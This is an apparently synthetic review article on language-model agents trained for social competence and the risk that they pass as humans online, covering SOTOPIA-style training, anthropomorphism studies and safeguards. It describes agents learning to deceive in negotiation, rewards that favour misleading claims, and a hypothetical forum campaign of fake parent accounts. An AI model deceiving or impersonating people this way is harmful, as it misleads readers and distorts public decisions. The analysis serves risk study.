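# Socially capable language-model agents posing as humans online: anthropomorphism, manipulation and proposed safeguards

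## What socially capable agents are and why they cause concern

Socially capable language-model agents are programs that pursue a goal by talking with people. One might haggle over the price of a chair, persuade a customer to renew a subscription, or argue one side of a local dispute on a web forum. They run on the same kind of language model as a chatbot, and several research groups now train such models to do better in negotiation, persuasion and other dealings where the parties want different things. This work raises two concerns. People may credit the agents with human qualities, such as sympathy or good faith, that nobody meant to suggest. Whoever deploys an agent may also use it to influence people who do not know they are dealing with a machine. Researchers have proposed three safeguards: telling people that the other party is a machine, rewarding agents in training for completing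 tasks rather than for influencing people, and auditing.

### From language model to forum post

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It gives each possible next word a probability based on the words so far, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these probabilities: p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · p(w₃ | w₁, w₂), and so on. Developers train the model on very large amounts of text, much of it from the web, by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns that text a higher probability. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) points out that the model does not itself write anything. Other software draws a word from the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, and this procedure involves no goal or listener.

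Further training gives the model goals. Fine-tuning trains it on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as transcripts in which a skilled negotiator gets a good price, until its replies resemble them. Reinforcement learning does not need examples to copy. The model produces several replies to the same situation, a scoring procedure gives each a numerical reward, and training adjusts the parameters to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model's behaviour therefore depends heavily on what earns a reward. If the reward rises whenever a customer sounds pleased, training will favour anything that makes customers sound pleased, including flattery.

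An agent is a language model set up to pursue a goal over several steps. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an AI agent acts on its environment, for example on the web, with little or no human oversight. It also distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines a model with interfaces, filters and other components. This distinction matters on a forum because a language model has no account and cannot log in. The operator, the person or organisation that deploys the agent and sets its goal, has to supply the account and the other components.

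In rough outline, the operator's software fetches the thread and places it in the model's input, below the operator's instructions. The model produces a reply, or a code word that means "wait". The software posts any reply from the operator's account, checks the thread an hour later, adds any new answers to the input and repeats the process. The operator writes the instructions once and doesn't have to read any of the posts.

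Those instructions usually include a persona, a character for the agent to play, with a name, a history or opinions. Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, write the arrangement as a formula. The agent's reply at turn i is a draw from the model π:

aᵢ ~ π( · | s, p, g, h)

Here s is the scenario, p the persona, g the agent's goal and h everything that either party has said so far; the vertical bar means "given". The same model will write as a retired engineer or a mother of two, depending on p. The other party can read the conversation but cannot see the instruction that sets g.

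### How the concern developed

People credited programs with understanding long before there was much reason to. Between 1964 and 1966, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, which was the first program designed explicitly for interaction with humans, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. ELIZA searched a typed sentence for keywords and rearranged the sentence by a rule that worked whatever the other words were. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, compared it to a foreigner who hears "I am very unhappy these days", understands only "I am", and asks how long the speaker has been very unhappy these days.

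Weizenbaum made the program play a psychotherapist because a therapist can appear to know nothing of the world without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has some purpose in asking. Patients also credit their partner with background knowledge, insight and reasoning ability. Weizenbaum observed that all of this is "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

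Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum meant ELIZA as a platform for research on how people interpret machines, not as a chatbot. In a sardonic 1962 article on a program for the board game gomoku, Weizenbaum had already suggested a measure of success for anyone who writes "artificially intelligent" programs: the percentage of observers fooled, multiplied by the time they take to catch on. The ELIZA paper, in a passage that Shrager quotes, reports that some subjects were very hard to convince that the program was not human, but this is an anecdote with no count of subjects. The same passage sketches two experiments that Weizenbaum never ran: one in which subjects believe that a person is typing the replies, and one in which they know that it is a machine.

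In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, listed 21 risks of language models, several of which concern conversation. A user who finds an agent human-like may infer that it has a stable identity or is capable of empathy, and so trust it too much. This can happen without deception, since people respond socially to human-like chatbots even when they know they are chatbots. The group also cited an experiment in which people disclosed more private information to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one. Under malicious uses, they judged that the biggest disinformation risk was arguably the creation of false "majority opinions", and gave the example of a 2017 US government consultation on net neutrality that was overwhelmed by automated submissions. They classed all of these risks as "anticipated" for language models, said further analysis was needed to establish how likely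 they were, and described research on how people interact with powerful language agents as sparse.

In *SOTOPIA* (2023), Zhou, Zhu and colleagues built a simulated world in which language models, and sometimes people, play invented characters with private goals, such as selling a used car for no less than $3,400. In an appendix, the researchers warned that attributing human characteristics to AI systems could lead to unrealistic expectations and manipulation, and that models which learn to persuade or negotiate with humans "may lead to social manipulation". They wrote that they did not intend to create agents indistinguishable from humans, and argued that an agent which plays many characters is less likely to seem like one consistent person.

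This is in some tension with the rest of the work. SOTOPIA scores agents partly on how natural and realistic their behaviour is, and the human participants did not know whether their partner was a model. Playing many characters is also a feature of the laboratory setting, whereas an operator on a forum can keep one persona going for months.

Wang and colleagues, who include researchers at Alibaba and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, trained a model in the SOTOPIA world. In their ethics statement, they warn that increasing social competence may lead to unintended anthropomorphism or to the misuse of agents "in online discourse to influence or manipulate human users". They kept their own work inside simulations and restricted their rewards to "task-based rather than influence-based outcomes". Outside simulations, they encourage explicit non-human disclaimers, and they call for human oversight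 and for auditing to prevent misuse. They describe each safeguard only briefly and offer no supporting evidence. The difference between task-based and influence-based rewards is also not obvious in a negotiation, where the task is to change what the other party does.

### The argument in four premises

None of these warnings spells out how training a model to bargain in a simulation could end in harm to somebody reading a forum. Set out in full, the reasoning needs four premises:

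1. Training on social goals makes agents more competent with people.
2. Competence leads people to see an agent as human-like, or to take it for a human.
3. Those beliefs give the agent influence that it would otherwise lack.
4. Operators can exploit that influence covertly and at scale.

If premises 1 to 3 hold, agents can cause harm that nobody intends. Suppose a clinic deploys a booking assistant trained to put patients at ease. Patients start to feel that it understands them, and one of them acts on a passing remark it makes about a medicine. The clinic has told no lies and did not want to influence anyone's treatment. Misuse also requires premise 4, that an operator wants the influence, can hide its source, and can repeat the deception many times at low cost. Evidence against premise 3 would therefore weaken both concerns, but even a perfect method of catching dishonest operators would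 not prevent unintended harm like that in the clinic example.

An agent can also learn dishonest methods that no operator asked for. Weidinger and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which two agents, trained by reinforcement learning to negotiate in ordinary language, developed ways to deceive each other by trying to reach their goals.

The quantitative evidence for the first premise comes from simulation. In SOTOPIA, Wang and colleagues' starting model scored 6.71 out of 10 for reaching its goals. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, it scored 8.78, compared with 8.19 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o was both the model's conversation partner and the scorer in these tests. It is plausible that the same skill carries over to people, but this is an assumption.

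The second premise combines two different beliefs. A person can find an agent warm and understanding while knowing that it is software, and can also believe that a curt, dull account is human. ELIZA is a difficult case for this premise, since it had almost no competence and still convinced some people. Competence probably lengthens the time before people catch on, which was Weizenbaum's 1962 measure. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar claim by Cappelen and Dever, who hold that the impression of a real speaker soon disappears with ELIZA but survives long conversations with current models. Freire and colleagues reply that accuracy can still decline over many turns, and that a more consistent performance would not show that there is a mind behind it and might only strengthen the illusion. A stronger illusion would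 still support premise 2, because the premise is about what people believe and not whether they are right.

Premise 3 holds only if the same words would have persuaded people less had they known an agent wrote them. Correct figures on class sizes, for example, may change a reader's mind whether the reader thinks a person or a machine wrote them. The findings on human-like chatbots that Weidinger and colleagues collected offer some support for the premise, but they concern how credible people found a chatbot and how much they told it, and the chatbots were far simpler than current agents.

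On premise 4, the net neutrality consultation shows that an operator can fake a majority without any social competence, because nobody replies to comments sent through a submission form. Social competence starts to save money on forums, where people do reply. Weidinger and colleagues note that most scams of the time opened with an automated message and passed to a human once the victim replied; a language model could carry on the exchange by itself. Premise 4 is therefore partly independent of the other three, and some of the harm it describes would remain even if people never warmed to a machine.

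### A school closure on a town forum

Suppose a town council proposes to close a primary school, and residents are arguing about the plan on the town's forum. A campaign group that wants to keep the school open sets up an agent to argue its side. The group could do this in four ways.

| Version | What the forum shows | What readers would normally assume |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled agent | One account, with a notice that the writer is an AI | A machine is arguing against the closure |
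| Unlabelled agent | One account, with an ordinary username and an empty profile | A resident is arguing against the closure |
| False parent | One account, whose profile and posts claim two children at the school | A parent with a personal stake is arguing against the closure |
| Ten "parents" | Ten such accounts with different names and histories, which back one another up | Ten families have separately come to the same view |

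The labelled and unlabelled agents share the same model, goal and campaign group, and the group can choose to have both use the same facts about class sizes and bus routes. Their posts can be identical. The label belongs to the account, so the operator can remove it without changing the formula for the agent's replies. Even when present, the label identifies the agent only as a machine and doesn't disclose its operator or purpose.

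An agent posing as a parent makes false claims in the posts themselves. "My daughter would have to cross the ring road" reads as firsthand testimony, and a reader who believes it thinks they have learned about a particular child and road, though the daughter does not exist. The unlabelled agent could avoid saying anything untrue about itself and let readers draw their own conclusion, but the parent persona requires false statements. Researchers have already run undisclosed agents with invented life stories on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum.

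Each of the ten "parents" deceives in the same way as the single false parent, using the same kinds of sentences, and a moderator who read any one account in full would find no sign of the other nine. Together, they also misrepresent how many people object, because a councillor who counts the objections will count ten.

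## How social competence is measured and trained

The false parent in the school thread has to answer neighbours who disagree, notice which of them are wavering and drop arguments that aren't working. This takes social competence, the ability to reach goals in conversation by reading and responding to the other party. Most papers call it social intelligence. Premise 1 is that training on social goals makes agents more socially competent with people, but most of the evidence comes from agents interacting with each other.

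### Fluency, knowledge and warmth

An agent can write faultless sentences without answering the question it was asked. In one episode described by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta, had to find out whether they had a friend in common. They failed because the Llama model kept ignoring the question, even after GPT-4 pointed this out. Llama-2-70b-chat matched or beat GPT-3.5 on several standard language tests, but in the SOTOPIA simulation it averaged 5.38 out of 10 for reaching its goals, compared with 6.45 for GPT-3.5. *SocialVeil* (2026), which tests agents under communication barriers, likewise argues that static question-and-answer tests do not fully capture real interaction.

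Skill at reasoning doesn't reliably carry over to social tasks either. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through problems at length before answering, scored 8.09 and 7.92 for reaching their goals, slightly below GPT-4o's 8.19.

Warmth can even hinder an agent in a negotiation. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 always rephrased its partner's last remark before answering, a technique called active listening, and that it tended to offer compromises. When its target price was $454, it sometimes opened by offering exactly $454, so any haggling raised the price above its target. People opened at $400 and often settled below $454. They also averaged 16.8 words per turn, compared with GPT-4's 45.5.

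### A SOTOPIA episode

In one SOTOPIA scenario, an antique chair is on sale for $100. The buyer's private goal is to get it for $80 and the seller's is to get $90, so they cannot both fully succeed. Each agent also plays one of 40 characters, with an occupation, a personality, moral values and a secret. Friends, relatives and partners can see all of each other's profiles except the secrets, acquaintances can see a few facts, and strangers can see nothing.

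The agents then take turns. On each turn, an agent may speak, gesture, take a physical action, stay silent or leave. The episode ends when one of them leaves or after 20 turns. A language model then reads the transcript and scores each agent on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge asks about the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How close did the buyer come to getting the chair for $80? |
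| Believability | 0 to 10 | Did the buyer act naturally and in character? |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Did the buyer learn anything new and important? |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Do the two get on better or worse than before? |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Did the buyer gain or lose by the deal? |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Did the buyer give away the secret in the profile? |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Did the buyer break a norm or a law? |

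The overall score is the unweighted mean of the seven scores. With these ranges it cannot exceed 5.7, so even good agents have overall scores that look low. The full test has 90 scenarios with five pairs of characters each, and later papers also report results on a hard set of 14 scenarios.

To check GPT-4's scoring, Zhou and colleagues had people rate 200 episodes. On goal completion, GPT-4's scores had a correlation with the human scores of 0.71 for characters played by models and 0.78 for characters played by people, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For characters played by models, the correlation was 0.56 on relationship, 0.45 on believability and only 0.22 on keeping secrets. The goal scores are therefore the most trustworthy, but they may be somewhat high, because GPT-4 usually gave the higher score when it disagreed with the human raters.

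### Sharing out the credit

A buyer who ends with a goal score of 9 may have made ten remarks, one of them decisive and another a blunder. Rewarding the whole conversation rewards both. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, divide the credit instead. Once a conversation is over, GPT-4o reads all of it and gives each utterance a credit A between 0 and 1. The reward r for an utterance is this credit multiplied by G, the goal score of the whole episode:

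r = G × A

If G is 9, a decisive offer with a credit of 1 earns 9 and a pleasantry with a credit of ⅓ earns 3. The same decisive offer would also earn 3 in a negotiation that later collapsed and ended with a G of 3. The credits within a conversation do not have to add up to 1.

An agent can't see how a conversation will end while it is still going on, so Yu and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these labels from the dialogue so far. The reward model then scored the agent's replies during reinforcement learning. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba that had first learned to imitate dialogues generated by GPT-4o.

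How credit was shared among utterances made a large difference. On the hard set, the imitation stage alone gave a goal score of 6.76. Rewarding every utterance with the full episode score lowered it to 5.61, while assigning credits that had to add up to 1 left it almost unchanged at 6.74. Removing that constraint raised it to 7.21. *SAVOIR* (2026) assigns credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory that estimates one contribution by comparing results with and without it across many combinations of the others.

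The second step in SOTOPIA-RL brings in dimensions other than the goal. GPT-4o assigns credit in the same way for, say, relationship, and the software rescales the rewards in each dimension to run from 0 to 1. The final reward is a weighted average:

r = (γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + … + γ_N r_N) / N

Here N is the number of dimensions, r₁ to r_N are the rescaled rewards and γ₁ to γ_N are their weights. Yu and colleagues chose goal, relationship and knowledge, each with a weight of 1. A friendly remark that scores 0.9 on relationship, 0.6 on knowledge and 0.3 on the goal gets a combined reward of 0.6, as does a blunt offer with the relationship and goal scores swapped.

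An agent trained only on the relationship reward reached a goal score of 7.24 on the hard set, about the same as the 7.21 of an agent trained only on the goal reward. An agent trained on all three rewards scored 7.81. Yu and colleagues suggest that rapport and curiosity keep a conversation flowing, and that several partly independent signals make the reward model more robust. The choice of tasks probably also helps, because most SOTOPIA scenarios are fundamentally cooperative, as Zhou and colleagues note, and a partner who feels well treated has room to make concessions.

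The advantage of combining the rewards is less secure than the headline figure suggests. Doubling the weight on relationship gave 7.27, doubling knowledge gave 7.41, and doubling the goal gave 7.05, which is below the result for the goal alone. These differences are as large as the gain from combining the rewards, although Yu and colleagues write in their main text that the weights have little impact.

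The relationship result matters for both anthropomorphism and manipulation. A developer who wants only a better negotiator may train a friendlier one, because friendliness helps. Misleading claims can help too, and Yu and colleagues give the example of a negotiator who secures a better outcome with one. Under r = G × A, such a claim receives the same reward as an honest one that contributed as much to the goal. The three dimensions in the final reward do not include social rules, which might have penalised the misleading claim.

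Training had two side effects. The agent's utterances grew from an average of 37 words after imitation to 77, more than four times the length of a human turn in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. The agent also gave away more secrets, and its secret-keeping score on the full test fell from −0.09 to −0.61. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) takes length into account by counting an agent's words and turns alongside its SOTOPIA scores.

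### Choosing a strategy before replying

Wang and colleagues (August 2026) split each turn into two steps. The model first reasons about the situation and writes a short strategy with an objective. It then writes the reply from the strategy, without seeing the earlier reasoning. In one of their examples, a character has neglected an old friend called Sophia for a new one. The objective is to rebuild trust, and the strategy is to greet her warmly, acknowledge her feelings, share a meaningful memory and propose a plan. The reply describes a hike on which the two got lost and found a hidden waterfall. This is good role-play between fictional characters, but an account that posted it on a real forum would be falsely claiming a shared past.

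Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, supplied the rewards in training. It estimated how far the agent had got towards its goal, from 0 to 10, before and after each reply. If s is the score before the reply and g the change, the goal reward is:

reward = (ĝ + 1) / 2, where ĝ = g / (10 − s) for a rise and ĝ = g / s for a fall

The formula divides each change by the largest change possible in that direction. A rise from 6 to 8 gains two of the four points available, so ĝ is 0.5 and the reward is 0.75. A fall from 8 to 6 loses two of the eight points that could be lost, so ĝ is −0.25 and the reward is 0.375. No change gives a reward of 0.5.

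The scaling matters mainly when some replies raise the score and others lower it. The training procedure generates eight replies to the same point in a dialogue, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all eight replies raise the score, they share the divisor 10 − s, which cancels out, apart from the effect of a separate penalty for repetition. It does not cancel in a mixed group, where a one-point gain counts four times as much as a one-point loss when the score is 8, and a quarter as much when the score is 2. The agent therefore learns to avoid damage early on and to press for completion near the end.

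The method's other main feature is a check for noise in Claude's scores. Wang and colleagues made eight versions of each of 50 dialogues, differing only in a space, a punctuation mark or a single word. The variance of the scores within a set, a measure of their spread, still ran as high as 0.6. During training, the software therefore first computes the variance of the goal scores for the eight replies. If it exceeds a threshold, the replies earn the goal reward. Otherwise, the software treats them as equally good for the goal and rewards them for following the strategy.

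The best variance threshold was 0.3. Eight replies that score 6, 6, 7, 6, 6, 7, 6 and 6 have a variance of about 0.19, which is below the threshold, so the strategy is the deciding factor. If they score 5, 8, 6, 7, 5, 8, 6 and 7, the variance is 1.25 and the goal is the deciding factor instead. About a third of the sets with trivial edits had variances between 0.4 and 0.6, so some noise still exceeds the threshold.

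The finished agent scored 8.78 on the full test, 7.2% higher than GPT-4o's 8.19. On the hard set, again with GPT-4o as partner and judge, it scored 7.65 to GPT-4o's 6.97, a 9.8% gain. Most of the improvement on the full test came from imitation. The untrained model scored 6.74 with the two-stage prompt, and copying GPT-4o's best dialogues raised its score to 8.27, above GPT-4o's own average. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the goal alone reached 8.56, so the strategy rewards and the switch together account for the last 0.22.

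The version of GPT-4o tested is also old, dating from August 2024, and the newest model in the comparison is from early 2025. *SAVOIR* adds Gemini 2.5 Pro but keeps GPT-4o as judge and partner. These comparisons show that special training can lift a small model above a large one from 2024, but none includes a leading model from 2026. It is therefore unclear whether such training adds anything to the best current models, which may have picked up much of the same skill from their general training.

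### Modelling the other party and imitating people

"Theory of mind" is psychologists' term for understanding other people's mental states. In *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained an agent called ToMA to write down guesses about mental states before it speaks. In one scenario, two friends are camping in the cold with a single blanket, and one of them wants to keep it. Given the opening turns of a dialogue, the model writes two guesses about what each party believes, wants or feels, and two utterances for each guess. Software simulates up to four turns of dialogue following each of the four candidates, and another model scores how well both campers have done. The researchers keep candidates with an average score of at least 9, or the best one if none reaches 9, and fine-tune the model to produce both the guess and the utterance.

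The score is an average over both parties. A candidate that gets one camper the whole blanket (10) and leaves the other freezing (2) therefore scores 6 and usually drops out, while a plan to take turns that earns 9 for each stays in. Wang and colleagues' goal reward, by contrast, counts only the agent's own goal.

On the hard set, the 7-billion-parameter version of ToMA reached a goal score of 6.32. The same model scored 5.26 without the method and 5.86 when it was only instructed to write down mental states. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano scored 6.67 with that instruction, but ToMA did better on relationships, at 2.33 against 1.51. These scores are not comparable with those of Wang and colleagues because GPT-5-mini was the judge and each agent talked to a copy of itself. Hwang and colleagues select the guesses that help the agent and do not claim that they are true. A wrong guess about a partner can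 persist through training if it leads to an utterance that works.

In *HumanLLM*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead try to make models behave like people, faults included. They compiled 244 psychological patterns, such as assertiveness and the spotlight effect, which is people's tendency to overestimate how much others notice them. They generated 11,359 scenarios in which two to five patterns reinforce or oppose one another. For instance, an assertive character giving a speech should sound confident while privately worrying about the audience.

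The *HumanLLM* tests cover newer models than the SOTOPIA comparisons do. On a scale from −100% to 100% for how well the patterns interact, Gemini 3 Pro scored 85.1%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 79.5% and GPT-5 43.4%, which is lower than the 54.4% scored by an untrained open model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers' own 32-billion-parameter model scored 73.6%, while the model they built it from scored 65.8%. These scores don't measure social competence, because a model may portray a sulking character convincingly even if the character gets nothing he wants. They bear more on premise 2, since the training aims directly at human-likeness.

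*HumanLLM* also found that a model judge, GPT-5-mini, marked characters down for being unpleasant when it rated how human-like they were. It gave 5 out of 100 to one who defensively blamed outsiders for a failure, citing his lack of empathy, although he was meant to show that bias. Across 100 scenarios, its overall marks averaged 53.8, compared with 84.6 from three human experts, and the correlation between the two was only 0.43. With checklists of specific behaviours, the correlation rose to 0.90. SOTOPIA's judges also give overall marks, so they too may mistake niceness for skill.

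### Whether the gains carry over to people

Yu and colleagues tested whether their agent had merely learned to please one judge or exploit one partner. They repeated the hard test with five judges, and the agent beat the imitation-only version under all of them, by 0.86 to 1.49 points, which is evidence against overfitting to a single judge. The gain depended heavily on the partner, more than on the judge. It was 1.48 points with GPT-4o but only 0.17 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

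They also had people rate 28 conversations for each version of the agent, without knowing which version they were reading.

| Version of the agent | GPT-4o's goal score | Human raters' goal score |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method (imitation and self-training) | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Goal reward only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Goal, relationship and knowledge rewards | 7.81 | 5.89 |

The human raters ranked the versions in the same order as GPT-4o, which supports premise 1. But the total gain is 0.48 points by their scores and 0.97 by GPT-4o's. Going from one reward to three adds 0.60 points by GPT-4o's scores but only 0.09 by the human raters', and with so few conversations, 0.09 could easily be chance. GPT-4o had also supplied the credit labels for training, so the agent had been learning to do what GPT-4o rates highly.

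The other human checks are more limited. Three linguistics graduate students jointly picked the best strategies and replies for 50 dialogue contexts and preferred those produced by Wang and colleagues' method. For ToMA, people checked whether the judge's stated reasons were valid and accepted 93.3% of them. All of these people read transcripts instead of bargaining with the agent themselves, and they might have refused a price even if they admired the reply.

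Zhou and colleagues had people play 20 hard SOTOPIA tasks in live conversation with either GPT-4, which had no special social training, or another person, without knowing which. On goal achievement, GPT-4 scored 4.85, people facing it scored 5.95, and people facing each other scored 6.15. Because the test dates from 2023, it is weak evidence of how current models would do. But it suggests that an agent trained against models that offer compromises and open at their target price may learn to win concessions that a person would not make.

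Contact on a forum also lasts longer than 20 turns. *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) ran the same pair of characters through 40 consecutive episodes. When GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 had the full record of earlier episodes in their input, their goal and believability scores fell steadily, and they began to confuse their own identity with their partner's. Replacing the full record with short summaries largely fixed this for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. But in five further scenarios that depended on remembering earlier events, the models' goal scores dropped sharply while human players' scores held up. All of these models are from 2024, and later ones handle long inputs better, so an operator today would probably have less trouble keeping a false parent consistent for months.

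Another way to avoid relying on a judge is to check what the agents achieved. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) trains agents on verifiable outcomes. When the same model played both roles, verified success rose from 21.9% before training to 27.2% with a standard reinforcement-learning method and 28.3% with a new one. Results varied by about two points between runs, so training helped, but the new method may be no better than the standard one. Although the tasks differ from SOTOPIA's, a success rate below 30% is a reason to be cautious about a judge's score of 8.78 out of 10.

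Premise 1 is thus well supported for agents talking to other agents, but only weakly for agents talking to people. Persuasion experiments do test models directly on people, but persuasion is a narrower skill. Yu and colleagues leave tests of bargaining and rapport with human partners to future work, although such tests have been possible since 2023. Researchers could use Zhou and colleagues' chat interface to test the same small model in GPT-4's place before and after its training.

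## Seeing an agent as human-like and mistaking it for a human

Premise 2, that competence makes agents seem human, covers two different mistakes. The patient who feels that the clinic's booking assistant understands her knows that it is software, but is wrong about what a machine is like. The resident who reads the false parent's posts about the ring road wrongly believes that a neighbour wrote them, but reasons sensibly from there, since a real mother of two probably would worry about the traffic. Proof that the account was a machine would correct the resident's belief, but such proof would not correct the patient's.

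### Anthropomorphism and its neighbours

Freire and colleagues define anthropomorphism as an observer's attribution of human-like properties, such as emotions, intentions or social capacities, to something that is not human. Human-like design, which they also call anthropomimesis, is how somebody built or presented the system, for example with a name, a voice or emotional language. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) makes the same distinction between the human-likeness a machine possesses and the human characteristics people attribute to it. Either can occur without the other. People name robot vacuum cleaners that have no human features, and a chatbot called Alex that uses emojis may still seem thoroughly mechanical to a user.

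Mind perception is a broader term than anthropomorphism and means attributing mental capacities to anything. Psychologists often divide these capacities into agency, which includes planning and self-control, and experience, which includes pain and pleasure. Someone who thinks a chess program plans ahead attributes agency to it, but need not believe that it feels anything when it loses. The ELIZA effect is the narrower tendency to read more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. It is therefore a mistake by definition, while anthropomorphism need not be.

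People also respond socially to machines without holding false beliefs about them. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives*, describe a long line of research, known as "computers as social actors", in which people apply social norms to devices they know to be devices. For example, a user who thanks a chatbot would probably deny that it appreciates the thanks.

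Anthropomorphism is hard to measure. A participant who rates a chatbot 5 out of 7 for human-likeness may believe that it has feelings, or may only mean that it writes like a person, which is often true. Ferrario and colleagues reviewed 22 studies and found broad agreement that anthropomorphism is a kind of attribution, but considerable disagreement about how to measure it.

### Why language has this effect

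People anthropomorphize with little prompting. In a classic experiment that Freire and colleagues recount, people watched triangles and circles move about a screen and saw pursuit, conflict and fear. One evolutionary explanation is that detecting too many agents is safer than detecting too few, because mistaking a windblown bush for a predator does little harm, while missing a real predator can be fatal.

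Language is a much stronger cue than movement. Descartes held that the only reliable outward sign of thought was the ability to reply fittingly to whatever anyone might say. Until recently only people could do this at length, so inferring a mind from a good conversation was almost always correct. Freire and colleagues call the mistaken inference of a mind in language models "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. They suggest that grammar may contribute, because a sentence such as "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" puts the program in the place of a speaker.

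Expertise offers little protection. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, describe anthropomorphism as an automatic response that occurs even in people with advanced technical knowledge. They looked for it in the abstracts of 158,847 computer science papers, using a measure called AnthroScore. Software hides the word for the system in a sentence and has a language model estimate which pronoun would fit the gap:

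A = log [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ]

If "he" and "she" together have a probability of 0.6 and "it" has 0.2, the ratio is 3 and A is about 1.1. Any score above 0 means that a human pronoun fits better than "it". The share of abstracts with at least one sentence scoring above 0 rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024, and among papers that mention large language models it reached 48%. These figures are evidence about wording more than belief, because a researcher who writes that a model "understands" a question may be using shorthand.

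Some attributions of human traits to agents are reasonable. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the best way to predict some systems is to treat them as if they had beliefs and goals, which he called taking the intentional stance. Someone haggling with the SOTOPIA agent that is trying to buy a chair for $80 can predict its next offer by assuming that it "wants" a low price. There is no similar support for assuming that a rude counter-offer would hurt its feelings. Freire and colleagues argue that each capacity attributed to an agent needs its own evidence. Ibrahim and Cheng want researchers to rely less on human analogies, but acknowledge that such analogies have led to useful techniques, such as prompting a model to solve a problem step by step. Some of the ethicists whom Ferrario and colleagues reviewed go further and defend human-like agents as an aid to autonomy, well-being and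 inclusion.

An attribution matters for premise 2 only if it leads someone to rely on a quality the agent lacks. The clinic's patient can safely say that the assistant "knows" her appointment time, but she is in danger if she concludes that it cares about her and so would have warned her about the medicine.

### Warmth and competence

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of premise 2. In the study, 115 people exchanged messages with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0, for a total of more than 2,000 short interactions. For 58 of them, instructions to the chatbot separately set its warmth (friendliness) and competence (capability and coherence) to a minimal, medium or maximal level. For the other 57, the instructions did the same for cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective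 empathy (appearing to share the feeling). Each participant met all nine combinations twice and rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every two interactions.

| Quality raised from minimal to maximal | Change in human-likeness | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No significant effect | +2.31 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No significant effect |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |

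Competence had by far the largest effect on trust and no detectable effect on human-likeness. The topic of conversation also mattered. In the warmth and competence group, people who discussed relationships or a healthy lifestyle rated the chatbot's human-likeness 4.09 on average, compared with 3.32 among those who discussed biology or history.

This appears to contradict premise 2, but what Kadambi and colleagues call competence is closer to knowing the subject and making sense than to social competence. Cognitive empathy, which is a large part of social competence, did raise human-likeness. Warmth can be a by-product of social training, since rewarding friendliness also helped agents reach their goals in the SOTOPIA-RL experiments. A more defensible premise is that social training tends to make agents warmer and more attentive, and that people see such agents as more human-like.

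Even this version has a limit, because almost all the gains in human-likeness came between the minimal and medium levels, and none of the differences between medium and maximal was significant. Since ordinary chatbots are already friendly, further training may do little to make them seem more human. The results in the table also weaken the link to premise 3, because the quality that did most to make the chatbot seem human was not the one that did most to make people trust it.

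The experiment has weaknesses. The participants were about 21 years old on average, and meeting nine versions in a row probably made the differences between them more noticeable. The more competent versions also seemed warmer to participants, so the two settings were not fully separate. Kadambi and colleagues write that friendliness without competence made the chatbot seem less human, but they found no significant interaction between the two. They also told everyone that the chatbot was an AI, so the experiment bears only on the patient's mistake, not the resident's.

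### Which behaviours make an agent seem human

In the first study of *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. The participants knew that it was a chatbot, and it was instructed not to claim human characteristics. Nearly 68% still rated it somewhat or completely human-like, and 75% gave it one of the two highest ratings for being conscious.

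When participants were asked to describe what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, so the second figure is less alarming than it looks. More common answers were the flow of the conversation (32.1%), the chatbot's grasp of their perspective (24.4%) and the speed of its replies (22.5%). People will apparently tick a box for consciousness when a questionnaire offers one, even if the idea played little part in their impression.

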